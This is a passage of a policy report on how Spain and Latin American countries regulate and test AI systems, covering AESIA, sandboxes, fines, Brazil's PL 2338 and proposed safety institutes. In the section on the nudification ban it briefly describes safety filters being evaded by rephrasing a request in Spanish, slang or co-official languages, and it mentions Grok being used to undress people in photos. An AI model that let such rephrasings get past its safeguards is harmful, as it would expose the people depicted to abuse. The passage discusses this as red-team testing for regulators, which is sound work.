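AESIA's role is mainly to inspect tests that others run. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will let authorities like AESIA see a provider's documentation and test data and, as a last resort, its source code. The bill in the Congreso de los Diputados would also allow supervisors to require tests by laboratories or specialised organisations. The provider would pay for these tests if they showed that its system broke the rules.

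This power could lead to testing in Spanish. If a Catalan applicant complained about the hiring tool, AESIA could order a laboratory to run matched CVs in Catalan and Spanish. But the bill does not require AESIA to test any system before sale, to test a fixed number each year or to publish the results. No safety results from AESIA's tests, such as harmful-response rates, appear to be public for ChatGPT, ALIA or any other model.

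AESIA is a regulator, unlike an AI safety institute such as Britain's, which can't fine developers. Its legal mandate is still in preparation, and it has little visible testing capacity. Spain could add that capacity without creating a new agency, for instance by paying the Barcelona Supercomputing Center or a university to run tests for the supervisors. The laboratory would need to be independent of the model's developer, which would rule out the Barcelona centre for ALIA.

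### The sandbox

Spain has come closest to officially testing AI systems with its regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies try out the rules with the authorities. A royal decree of November 2023 set up the sandbox to try out the AI Act's requirements while the Act was still a draft. The Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and AI, not AESIA, ran it.

Companies applied with a description of their system, and in April 2025 the ministry chose 12. The selection criteria included how innovative, transparent and mature each system was, its social or business impact, and whether the group would cover different kinds of high-risk use. These criteria make sense for learning about the rules, but they favour well-prepared companies, so a good result for the group would be weak evidence about the many firms that did not apply.

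Participants worked through requirements such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, then assessed their own compliance using the authorities' guidance. The exercise mainly tested whether a company could follow the rules and document that it had. A company could do this well and still have a system that ranked Catalan CVs poorly, if it had not included any in its tests.

The main public result is a set of 16 guides that AESIA published in December 2025. Two introduce the Act, 13 cover individual requirements such as data, accuracy and incident reporting, and one explains the accompanying checklists. They are not binding, and they predate the July 2026 amendments. They are still useful to a small Spanish provider because the Act doesn't explain how to choose a threshold or write a test plan.

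The test scores of the 12 systems do not appear to be public. Confidentiality probably helped to attract participants, but it prevents outsiders from knowing which faults the sandbox found or whether companies fixed them. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026), which ran the programme, called the experience satisfactory when it announced the bill. The ministry may be right that companies benefited, but that does not show that the systems became safer.

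The bill would repeal the decree and make AESIA responsible for the new sandbox that the AI Act requires. Annual reports on the sandbox would have to be public. They would be more useful to other evaluators if they listed the languages and groups each participant had tested, which would not require revealing trade secrets.

### Whether AESIA can impose fines

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that AESIA has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. The AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Article 99 requires each member state to write its own penalty rules, and Spain has not finished doing so.

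AESIA almost certainly can't impose valid fines under the AI Act yet. According to the bill's preamble, only a law passed by parliament can define offences, grade penalties and give an authority the power to impose them. AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which ranks below such a law. The government would also hardly need a bill to create this power if AESIA already had it. One could argue that AESIA can already impose fines because the AI Act defines the banned practices and the maximum fines and applies directly in Spain, but a company fined today would have a strong ground for appeal.

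The government approved the bill on 26 May 2026 and parliament published it on 12 June. Members had until 30 June to propose amendments. In August, a dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados still described the bill as assigned to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation, and there is no sign that parliament has passed it since. A few provisions, on police use of biometric identification and on elections, have the rank of organic law, so an absolute majority of the lower house (176 of 350 members) must approve the whole text in a final vote, and the present government has no majority of its own.

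If the bill passes unchanged, the maximum fines will be:

| Breach | Example | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious, banned practice | Using AI to infer employees' emotions at work | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Very serious, other | Failing to report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% |
| Serious | Selling a hiring tool without a conformity assessment | €7.5 million or 1% |
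| Minor | Giving the authority incomplete information | €500,000 or 0.5% |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €20 million for selling an untested hiring tool, and one with a turnover of €4 million up to €40,000. Companies would get 25% off for admitting responsibility and another 25% off for paying voluntarily. Together these would reduce the small provider's fine to €20,000, which could be less than the cost of proper tests in four languages.

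Spain has chosen a lower limit on fines for missing tests than the AI Act, which allows up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most high-risk duties. Supervisors could also withdraw or disconnect a system that had caused a serious incident, which may worry a provider more than the fine. Public bodies would not be fined. A regional employment service that used an untested ranking tool, for example, would receive only a warning and an order to correct the fault.

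As expected, AESIA appears to have issued no public fines under the AI Act. Enforcement so far has relied on other laws. In 2025, for example, the data protection agency fined someone for spreading a nude image made with AI.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The Omnibus also added two bans to the Act, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One covers AI systems that create realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It is aimed at apps like the one schoolchildren used in Almendralejo. The other covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

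A general image model could also break the ban. According to Osborne Clarke's text, selling a system is illegal if its purpose is to make such material. Selling a system is also illegal if the provider has not installed adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the material without significant technical changes.

The second condition makes testing almost unavoidable, because a provider can't know whether its safeguards are reliable without trying to defeat them. The ban doesn't specify a language either. But if a filter blocks "take off her clothes" but lets *quítale la ropa* through, anyone in Spain can reproduce the result, and the provider will struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate. Testers would also need to try slang, misspellings and Spain's co-official languages.

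The ban would not apply to the pupils in Almendralejo, because it restricts use by deployers and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. Their conduct falls under criminal law and data protection law. The ban is meant to stop companies from offering the app, although an anonymous developer outside Europe may ignore it.

Spain has a further gap because its bill makes AESIA the default authority for new bans but lists only points (a) to (h) of Article 5 as punishable. The EU added the new bans as points (ba) and (bb) a month after the Spanish parliament published the bill. Unless parliament adds them, which would take only a short amendment, AESIA could end up supervising the bans without a clear legal basis for fining anyone who breaks them.

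### The new dates and the argument over delay

The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
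|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, and the chapter on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of those models |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

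The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) first proposed the delay. The main argument was that the technical standards were late. These standards are supposed to translate phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures a company can follow. Without them, small companies that can't pay lawyers and engineers to interpret such phrases have to guess what they mean. Many countries, including Spain, had also not named their supervisors, and Spain still lacks a law to give its supervisors their powers.

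Civil rights groups objected that the delay would leave people without protection from systems already in use. It would also favour companies that had waited over those that had prepared on time. And the standards may still not be ready by the new date.

The Act's transitional rules strengthen the objection. In general, the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its provider later makes significant changes to its design. A company could therefore test a hiring tool only in English, launch it in Spain in November 2027, and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the Act's testing duties. Each month of delay adds to the number of such systems. However, many AI products change every few months, and tools that are updated often are less likely to remain exempt.

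Delay is easier to justify for the detailed paperwork than for testing. A provider can test its tool on CVs in Spanish and Catalan and compare the error rates without a European standard. An employer in Spain that wants this evidence before 2027 can ask for it in the purchase contract, and public employers could make it a condition of their tenders.

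## What Latin American laws and bills require to be tested

As of December 2026, Peru and El Salvador have general AI laws in force, but neither clearly requires anyone to test a system before people use it. Brazil's bill would require tests of high-risk systems, but the lower house has not voted on it. Chile, Colombia and Mexico have only bills and proposals. Regulators in the region have relied on older laws about personal data, consumers and children.

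### Classifying, assessing and testing

If the Dublin company in the earlier example also sells its hiring tool in Lima, someone classifies the tool's risk by comparing its purpose with a list in the law. This may take an afternoon and doesn't require running the tool.

An impact assessment describes whom the tool could harm, how badly, and what the company will do about it. Its writers might note that the tool could disadvantage applicants from the highlands and promise that a recruiter will review rejections. They can write this without finding out whether the tool disadvantages those applicants.

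The company tests the tool by running it on CVs and counting the errors. Only a test would reveal that the tool shortlists applicants from Puno, in the southern highlands, less often than equally qualified applicants from Lima.

These duties are easy to confuse because of their names. In Brazil's bill, an *avaliação preliminar* (preliminary evaluation) is a risk classification and an *avaliação de impacto algorítmico* is an algorithmic impact assessment, so neither is necessarily a test.

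| Instrument | Risk classification | Impact assessment | Testing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, Law 31814 and regulation | Yes | Apparently voluntary | No specific test | Digital government secretariat |
| El Salvador, AI promotion law | No list of high-risk uses | No general duty | Left to the agency's guidelines | National AI agency |
| Brazil, PL 2338 | Company's own check is optional | Required for high-risk systems | Required for high-risk systems | Data protection agency and sector regulators |
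| Brazil, companion bill | Authorities can reclassify a system | Authorities can order one | Authorities can order audits | The same bodies |
| Chile, bill 16821-19 | By the company | No separate general duty | Accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems | New data protection agency |
| Colombia, PL 043/2025 | Yes | For higher-risk systems | Details left to later rules | Science ministry and existing regulators |
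| Mexico, traffic-light proposal | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

None of these laws and bills requires testing in a particular language or regional variety. Where they mention bias or vulnerable groups, an evaluator could argue that a proper test has to include those groups, but the company would usually decide which groups to include.

### Peru

Peru passed Law 31814 in July 2023. The law is short and mostly promotes AI, though its principles include risk-based safety standards. The detailed binding rules are in Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, a September 2025 regulation that took effect in January 2026. Its duties are being phased in over several years, starting with sectors such as health, education and finance.

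The regulation bans some uses, such as mass surveillance without a legal basis, and lists others as high-risk, including hiring, credit and access to social programmes. Most duties fall on the organisation that deploys the system, which the regulation calls the *implementador*. The *implementador* of a high-risk system must inform people, protect their data, document how the system works and ensure that a person can intervene.

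These duties could lead a careful company to test its system, because a supervisor can't oversee a tool well without knowing how often it is wrong. But the regulation sets no error rate, sample size or test that a system must pass before launch, and it appears to treat impact assessments as good practice rather than a condition of use. An employer in Lima could therefore document the Dublin tool properly without learning how it treats applicants from Puno. The regulation also doesn't appear to require tests in Quechua or Aymara, although both are official languages where they predominate.

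The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, supervises the rules. The regulation has no scale of fines of its own. If a system harms someone, the penalty would have to come from another authority, such as Indecopi, which enforces consumer law.

### El Salvador

El Salvador's law of early 2025 aims to attract developers and is not modelled on the EU Act. It created a national AI agency, ANIA, and a register, and it offers registered developers legal protection if someone else misuses their technology. It has no EU-style list of high-risk uses with duties attached, and it leaves technical safety rules largely to ANIA.

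The protection from liability weakens one incentive to test, because a developer that could be sued over a harmful answer has a reason to find it first. The agency could restore that incentive by making protection depend on passing a test, and it could do this through its guidelines without waiting for parliament.

Schools are an obvious place to start testing. In December 2025, El Salvador's government and xAI announced a plan to bring xAI's chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools. Grok had the highest rates of harmful responses in the ten-language comparison by Zhang and colleagues, although that comparison did not include Spanish and children in class would ask different questions. A test designed for these schools would use questions from Salvadoran pupils, who generally say *vos* instead of *tú*, and would cover self-harm, sexual content and gang recruitment. The law does not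 itself require such a test before schools use Grok.

### Brazil's main bill

Brazil's PL 2338 began in the Senate in 2023. *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), a memo by the law firm Campos Thomaz, describes the original version as "largely inspired" by European law. That version would have required developers to classify their own systems, and to assess the impact and test the robustness of high-risk ones.

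The Senate then made the preliminary evaluation a good practice instead of a requirement. *Complementação de Voto* explains the change in a late 2024 report by Gomes, the bill's rapporteur (the senator responsible for its text). Gomes rejected an amendment to delete the evaluation altogether, saying it was important for sorting systems by risk.

For high-risk systems, the bill still requires reliability tests and an impact assessment by the developer or the organisation using the system, depending on its role. The maximum fine is R$50 million per infringement or 2% of turnover. But a company that skips the preliminary evaluation may never notice or admit that its system is high-risk.

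Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants lawmakers to make the preliminary evaluation compulsory. It argues that this would not hinder innovation, because Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and small companies could have lighter requirements. The exemption does protect laboratory work, but evaluation would still add a cost at launch, though comparing a product with a list costs far less than testing it.

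The exemption in Article 1 would cover laboratory experiments, but it would not allow companies to sell high-risk systems untested. Gomes also excluded tests in real conditions from the exemption, so a hospital that tried a diagnostic tool on patients would have to follow the law.

Gomes said the new version regulates more after the event and much less beforehand. Suppose a company wrongly decides that its hiring tool is not high-risk and never tests it. If the tool screens 1,000 Venezuelan applicants a month and shortlists them 3 percentage points less often than equally qualified Brazilians, about 30 people miss the shortlist each month because of this fault, or about 360 by the time an audit finds it a year later. Some of them can get compensation under rules that apply afterwards, but most will never know why they were rejected.

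Chatbots receive less attention. Senator Nelsinho Trad proposed an amendment with safety measures for systems that converse with users in natural language. Gomes rejected it, arguing that the subject needed hearings and perhaps its own law. A general chatbot that gives bad medical advice might therefore fall outside the high-risk duties, as it would under the EU Act. The Senate text does ban any system that makes it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever the developer intended.

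### The government's companion bill

On 8 December 2025, Brazil's president sent Congress a second bill to set up the authorities that would enforce the first. Only the president can propose laws that give new duties to federal agencies. Marques Junior (2025) reproduced the text for the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers.

A new council of up to five ministers and the head of the data protection agency, ANPD, would set AI policy and coordinate the regulators. Health, banking and other sector regulators would supervise AI in their own fields, and the ANPD would supervise any field without a regulator. The ANPD would also issue general binding rules and decide the format of impact assessments, so it could require companies to include test results broken down by region or group.

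Article 8 contains the strongest powers, allowing authorities to carry out or order audits, reclassify a system as high-risk and demand an impact assessment. These powers would partly make up for the preliminary evaluation being optional, because a regulator could correct a company's classification. Audits would also cover systems that have "relevant legal effects" on people, even if they are not high-risk. Gomes had removed that phrase from the main bill's criteria for stricter duties, so the two bills are not fully consistent.

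Article 5 would let the ANPD accredit institutions to receive data for audits and research, subject to protections for privacy and trade secrets. A university might then get records of real use, which outside testers usually lack. In certain competition cases, the antitrust authority could also order developers to open the data they used to train, validate and test high-risk systems.

Article 3 would allow, but not require, the federal government to support infrastructure for evaluating the safety of AI models. The government could support a public testing laboratory, for example, but the article sets no budget or deadline. Brazil has separate plans for evaluation bodies. The article also encourages Brazilian models suited to the country's culture, language and social conditions. This is the bill's clearest reference to language, but it concerns building models and would not require developers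 of foreign models to test them in Brazilian Portuguese.

### Why Brazil has not voted

The Senate approved PL 2338 on 10 December 2024, and the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal). A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September that year, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. Motta also wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections.

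By October, the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The government named it a priority for the end of the year, but it was still awaiting a vote on 19 November (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming*, 2026). The Chamber may well change the testing duties before it approves anything.

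Some deputies are working on narrower bills. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In August the committee approved PL 6706/25, which would explicitly apply data protection rules to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Committee approval does not make either bill law. Only the consumer bill's audits would come close to requiring testing.

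### Chile, Colombia and Mexico

Chile's government introduced bill 16821-19 in May 2024. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate, but it does not appear to have become law. The original text closely follows the EU AI Act. Companies would classify their own systems by risk, and providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Providers would almost certainly need to test their systems to demonstrate accuracy, but no outside body would have to approve the tests before sale. A new data protection agency would supervise compliance.

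Colombia's government filed PL 043/2025 in July 2025. The bill divides AI systems into risk levels, from prohibited to low, and gives the science ministry a leading role. It may have lapsed, because Colombia shelves ordinary bills that have not passed their first debate by the end of the legislative year, which was 20 June 2026. If so, supporters would have to file it again. Until Congress passes a law, the Colombian clinics in the earlier example have no AI-specific duty to test their chatbot.

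Mexican legislators have filed many AI proposals, including one from the governing party, Morena, that would classify uses of AI by risk with a "traffic light" system. Some legislators want to first amend Article 73 of the constitution to give Congress clear power to pass a general AI law for the whole country. Without such a law, the traffic light system and any tests attached to it are not binding.

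### What regulators can already demand

Existing laws apply to AI even if they never mention it. Brazil's data protection law, Law 13.709 of 2018, gives people the right to request a review of fully automated decisions. If a company cites trade secrets in refusing to explain such a decision, the national data protection authority (ANPD) can audit the system for discrimination. The ANPD can also require a company to produce an impact report on how it handles personal data.

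In August 2024, Colombia's data protection authority issued a circular on personal data in AI systems. Under it, organisations should carry out a privacy impact study before developing a system that is likely to put people's data at high risk. The clinics would probably have to write one, because their chatbot handles health information. The study should find out who can read a patient's diagnosis, but it would not test whether the chatbot mistakes a *tinto* (black coffee) for wine.

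Chile's stricter data protection law, Law 21.719, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 and requires impact assessments for risky processing. Mexico, by contrast, abolished its independent data protection institute in 2025 and gave the work to a government ministry, which may be less willing to investigate the government's own systems.

Consumer law can give companies a reason to test their AI products without requiring it. Brazilian judges may shift the burden of proof to the company when a consumer's claim is plausible or the consumer is at a disadvantage. If a patient says a paid health app recommended a dangerous dose, the company may have to show that its product was not defective. Good test results in Portuguese would help its case much more than good results on an English benchmark.

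Brazil's child protection law for digital services, Law 15.211 of 2025, has applied since March 2026. It covers services that children are likely to use and requires providers to manage risks to their health and safety. A chatbot popular with teenagers would fall under it whether or not Congress passes PL 2338.

Brazil's case against Grok came closest to official safety testing. In January 2026, after users around the world had used Grok to undress people in photographs, the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the consumer protection secretariat told the social network X to stop this. X replied that it had removed posts and suspended accounts. In February, the three bodies found the reply insufficient and ordered X to act. They said X had not supported its claims with adequate evidence and that preliminary tests by their own technical staff had found that the problem persisted.

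The staff tried Grok as a user would, and needed neither access to its internals nor an AI law. Any regulator with a few trained people can do the same. This works best when a single output shows the harm. Proving that a hiring tool is biased, by contrast, takes hundreds of matched applications and access to a system that only employers can use.

In an earlier case, in July 2024, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilians' posts or pay a fine of R$50,000 a day. Meta suspended some of its AI features in Brazil. The agency lifted the order in August, after the company agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. The agency did not examine whether Meta's models gave safe answers in Portuguese.

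The electoral court's ban on chatbots recommending candidates is more specific than any of the general bills, so AFP could check it with a simple question. A health regulator could write similarly specific rules, such as requiring medical chatbots to give the right emergency number.

### Whether to copy the EU

Supporters of the EU model argue that it protects fundamental rights and makes laws compatible across borders. A company that already keeps a risk file for Spain can reuse much of it in Chile. Small countries also don't have to write their own definitions, and their citizens get rights to an explanation or a human review that a law that only promotes AI would not provide.

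Compatible requirements help companies more with paperwork than with evidence. The Dublin company's file for Spain might contain tests on CVs in Spanish and Catalan but none on CVs from Peru. During Brazil's Senate debate, Senator Mara Gabrilli proposed a faster procedure for accepting foreign authorities' analyses in preliminary evaluations. That would make sense for a weapons test whose results hardly vary by country, but in hiring or health it could let a foreign result replace an evaluation based on local conditions. Gomes accepted parts of the amendment but did not list this procedure among them.

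FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, accepts that the lack of an AI law creates legal uncertainty but wants clear rules that promote innovation. Gomes went further and criticised the European approach as disproportionate and static. The EU has postponed most of its high-risk duties to December 2027, so countries that copy them cannot yet see how they work in practice.

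These laws and bills copy less of the EU AI Act than their shared vocabulary suggests. El Salvador took a different approach. Peru adopted the EU's risk categories without its compulsory tests before sale, and Brazil's Senate made the first step optional. These countries mostly left out the duty to test a high-risk system against thresholds chosen in advance, which is the part of the EU Act that matters most to an evaluator.

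Critics also say that Latin American countries lack the power over foreign developers that such laws depend on. Meta did change its practices in Brazil, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. The fine of R$50,000 a day is very unlikely to have been the reason, since it comes to roughly $3 million a year and Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion. Access to a market of more than 200 million people probably mattered more, so El Salvador, with about 6 million, could not count on the same response.

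PL 2338 and Peru's regulation both place duties on organisations that use AI models, which a country can do even if it has little influence over the developers. A hospital in Arequipa, for example, can test a chatbot and refuse to buy it even if the developer has no office in Peru. But the hospital can't inspect the training data or repair the model, so this approach is more useful for finding faults than for fixing them.

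The criticism about the most capable models is largely right. None of the six countries' laws or bills sets a computing-power threshold like the EU's, and none requires a developer to test whether people could lose control of a model. Brazil is a partial exception. Its Senate text imposes extra duties for general-purpose AI with "systemic risk", and the companion bill would let authorities designate particular general-purpose models as having "material relevance". But the Senate text ties systemic risk mainly to effects on fundamental rights, so until regulators decide, it is unclear whether helping someone make a biological weapon would count.

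Peru or Colombia would find it difficult to run such tests alone, and repeating tests that American and European evaluators have already done would be poor value. Before a ministry or public hospital buys a model, they could instead require the developer to hand over its existing safety results, separated by language, and to disclose if it has none in Spanish.

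## Latin American institutions, research groups and funding for evaluation

A ministry that obtains a developer's safety results still needs people who can check them. No Latin American government runs an AI safety institute that could do this. The region has a Brazilian regulator that is hiring technical staff, a few university teams that have built useful tests, and several small groups that rely largely on foreign donations.

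### Membership of the international network

The international network of AI safety institutes was founded in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By mid-2026 no Latin American country had joined, even as an observer, and there is no sign that one has since. Spain takes part only through the EU.

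A country may not need a finished institute to join. Kenya, France and Australia had no named institute in October 2024, according to a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. France later formed its institute by linking existing bodies without creating a new legal entity. Brazil or Chile could similarly link an agency and a university that already employ AI specialists.

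Brazil endorsed the declaration from the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it reportedly promised an institute focused on environmental uses of AI. The institute does not appear to have opened.

In July 2026 Brazil signed the founding document of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026). The organisation aims to develop global AI governance through open-source models that any company can adopt. Membership may bring Brazil technology and influence, but it does not replace joint testing. Brazilian researchers can already download many Chinese models, and their main shortage is of staff to test them.

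### The proposed Brazilian institute

In 2025, CEBRI, a foreign-policy think tank in Rio de Janeiro, published the most detailed plan for a Latin American institute, the "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" (AISO). ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, prepared the plan with CEBRI's support, and Microsoft paid part of the cost.

The AISO would have three functions:

- Research, such as testing advanced models and studying new risks.
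- Practical guidance, including test methods and technical guidelines that companies and ministries could follow.
- Cooperation between Brazilian organisations and foreign institutes.

It would adapt existing methods where possible, because developing new ones is slow and expensive. For example, it could take a British test of whether AI agents commit fraud, keep the scoring software, and have Brazilian specialists rewrite the tasks around Pix, the country's instant-payment system.

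The AISO would advise and have no power to make rules or impose fines. Companies may be more willing to show unreleased models to an adviser than to a regulator. But if a developer refused access, the AISO could test only what the public can use. To test anything else, it would have to persuade a body with legal powers, such as the data protection agency, to demand access.

CEBRI describes two ways to govern the institute. An independent centre could share control among government, companies, researchers and civil society, as Brazil's Internet Steering Committee does. It would be harder for one group to capture, but slower to make decisions, and officials might find it difficult to take part formally. A government-run institute would avoid that last problem, but it would struggle to raise money from outside the state, and a new government could quickly change its purpose.

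Giving companies a share of control also creates a risk, because a developer that helps choose which products the institute tests can steer attention away from its own. The institute could limit this by keeping companies out of decisions about individual tests and publishing what each funder pays. Microsoft's contribution to the design is a reason to settle these rules before the institute accepts any money, though it doesn't show that the company influenced the design.

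CEBRI and ITS Rio discussed the design with more than 40 researchers in Paris in February 2025, and with more than 25 Brazilian participants the following month. Two-thirds of the Brazilians represented government organisations. One conclusion from these meetings was that the AISO should concentrate on safety and on "red lines", uses of AI that should never be allowed, such as mass surveillance. That fits poorly with the institute's name and with the design, which gives as much weight to promoting AI as to safety.

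A ministry may be more willing to pay for an institute with this double mandate, because the institute also helps hospitals and small firms choose useful products. Testing whether a tool works is also similar to testing whether it is safe. However, an institute that has to increase the use of AI has a reason to play down bad results. There are similar doubts about the independence of Spain's AESIA, which is part of the ministry that promotes AI.

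The participants also worried about overlap. Inmetro, Brazil's metrology institute, already develops standards and checks whether products meet them. It has created a centre for applied AI, which will train specialists and bring together existing projects, according to Jornal do Sudoeste's *Inmetro cria seu próprio centro de inteligência artificial aplicada*. Some participants suggested building the AISO on Inmetro, which could combine public and private money because of its status as a scientific institution. This would probably be cheaper and faster than creating a new body. The AISO does not yet have a legal mandate or a budget.

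### Brazil's planned transparency centre

Brazil's government has its own plan for a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI. The centre was in the national AI plan that the science ministry published on 7 August 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. A government spending table assigns the centre R$40 million, all from the national science fund, as well as R$260 million to an AI centre for industry and R$12 million to an observatory that tracks AI in Brazil.

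On 20 August 2026 President Lula announced a new phase of the plan in Macaíba, in the north-east. *Lula anuncia supercomputador no RN e nova fase do plano brasileiro* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik Brasil, says the package included creating the transparency centre. CDO Magazine describes the centre as still planned and says the Federal University of Minas Gerais will operate it. Convergencialatina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026) mentions only a "structure focused on algorithmic transparency".

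None of these accounts gives an opening date or a new budget. The whole package was worth R$2.2 billion, according to *Brazil* (2026) by the Portuguese news agency Lusa, and two computing projects take up nearly all of it.

| Project | Public money | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer in Macaíba | About R$1 billion | Late 2027 |
| Computing centre in Rio de Janeiro, with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek | R$1.276 billion over five years | July 2027 |
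| Transparency centre | R$40 million in the national plan | Not announced |

The centre's R$40 million is about €7 million at the exchange rate Lusa uses, and less than 0.2% of the R$23 billion in the national plan. Spread over five years, it is R$8 million a year, which could still pay for a capable testing team. Assuming a specialist costs R$300,000 a year, 15 of them would cost R$4.5 million, leaving R$3.5 million that could pay doctors, lawyers and native speakers to write prompts and score answers.

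It is less clear whether the centre will test any AI systems. According to Sputnik Brasil, its subject is the governance of AI use in Brazil, which could mean testing models, reviewing companies' documents or writing guidelines. The centre could clarify this by publicly committing to test a few widely used systems each year and publish the results.

*Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that Brazil's federal government has more than 300 AI systems in use across 78 public bodies and is developing 600 more. The government had not yet completed a general policy for governing them. If the centre divided its R$40 million equally among all 900, it would have about R$44,000 (€7,600) to test each one. It would do better to test a few dozen systems thoroughly, starting with those that affect health, benefits or policing.

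In late November 2026, Brazil's federal comptroller's office, the CGU, published an audit that found weaknesses in how public bodies govern AI. *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that on 2 December the CGU adopted rules for its own AI systems, including a requirement for human supervision. Existing systems have 180 days to comply. A governance audit, like an impact assessment, does not measure how often a system is wrong.

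### Why computing power is not the main obstacle

The new supercomputer should reach 7,200 petaflops, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Brazil's most powerful machine today, Santos Dumont, reaches 27 petaflops. Companies, universities, scientific institutions and governments will be able to use the new one. Researchers could use it to test models, although Vilela says it is for training models, doing research and developing applications.

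Safety tests need very little of this capacity. Producing one token takes a model roughly two calculations per parameter. For a model the size of Latam-GPT, with 70 billion parameters, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take

2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 500 × 10,000 = 7 × 10¹⁷ calculations

At full speed the supercomputer would finish in a tenth of a second. Real programs use only part of a machine's theoretical speed, but even at 1% of that speed the job would take about ten seconds. If three clinicians each spent three minutes on each of those 10,000 answers, they would need 1,500 hours in total.

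A Brazilian university with a few suitable graphics processors can therefore start now rather than wait until late 2027. The supercomputer would be more useful for experiments that retrain large models, such as checking whether extra safety training in Portuguese also improves refusals in Spanish.

Training may be the more useful part of the project for evaluators. The tender requires the supplier to help train 5,000 Brazilians over five years. If 1% of them specialised in evaluation, Brazil would have 50 more evaluators.

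The Rio project also creates new models to test, a national language model and others in Portuguese. Its budget is about 32 times the transparency centre's. If the science ministry pays for both, the centre will need protection from pressure to approve the ministry's own model.

### Brazil's data protection agency

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, may be the public body in the region closest to testing AI systems. Its staff tried Grok themselves in early 2026. The agency is building an AI centre inside its technology department (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*). The centre is meant to give the agency the equipment and trained staff to analyse AI itself.

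The agency has about 500 employees. Its technology department grew from 17 people in April 2026 to 43 by September. Not all of them work on AI or know how to test a model, but the department is already larger than the Japanese AI safety institute, which had about 23 people in 2024.

The ANPD's regulatory sandbox involves three companies, in medical diagnosis, transport and financial security. They are working on how to explain automated decisions and make them easier to monitor. The agency expected to publish full results by the end of October 2026. It also planned to begin a second round in 2027 on the technical problems of Brazil's child protection law for digital services.

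A system can explain a decision clearly and still be wrong. For example, a diagnostic tool might accurately explain that it ruled out a tumour because of the image's contrast, yet miss more tumours in patients from one hospital than another. Other evaluators will learn much more from the sandbox if it also measures error rates for different groups.

The ANPD can demand documents from companies and punish them, powers that the AISO would lack. It is also monitoring generative AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which may lead to formal cases. Its main limitation is that its remit is data protection. A hiring tool that rejects an applicant uses personal data, as does an app that undresses someone in a photograph, but it is harder to argue that data protection law covers a chatbot that gives an anonymous user the wrong dose of a medicine.

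### What regional initiatives produce

Latin American governments cooperate on AI in several ways, but none of their joint initiatives appears to test models for safety.

| Initiative | Main product | Safety tests of models |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' meetings in Santiago (2023), Cartagena and Montevideo (both 2024) | Declarations and plans for cooperation | No |
| Regional AI index by CENIA and CEPAL | Scores for countries | No |
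| CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean | Money, including for Latam-GPT | No |
| fAIr LAC, from the Inter-American Development Bank | Guides and self-assessment tools | No |
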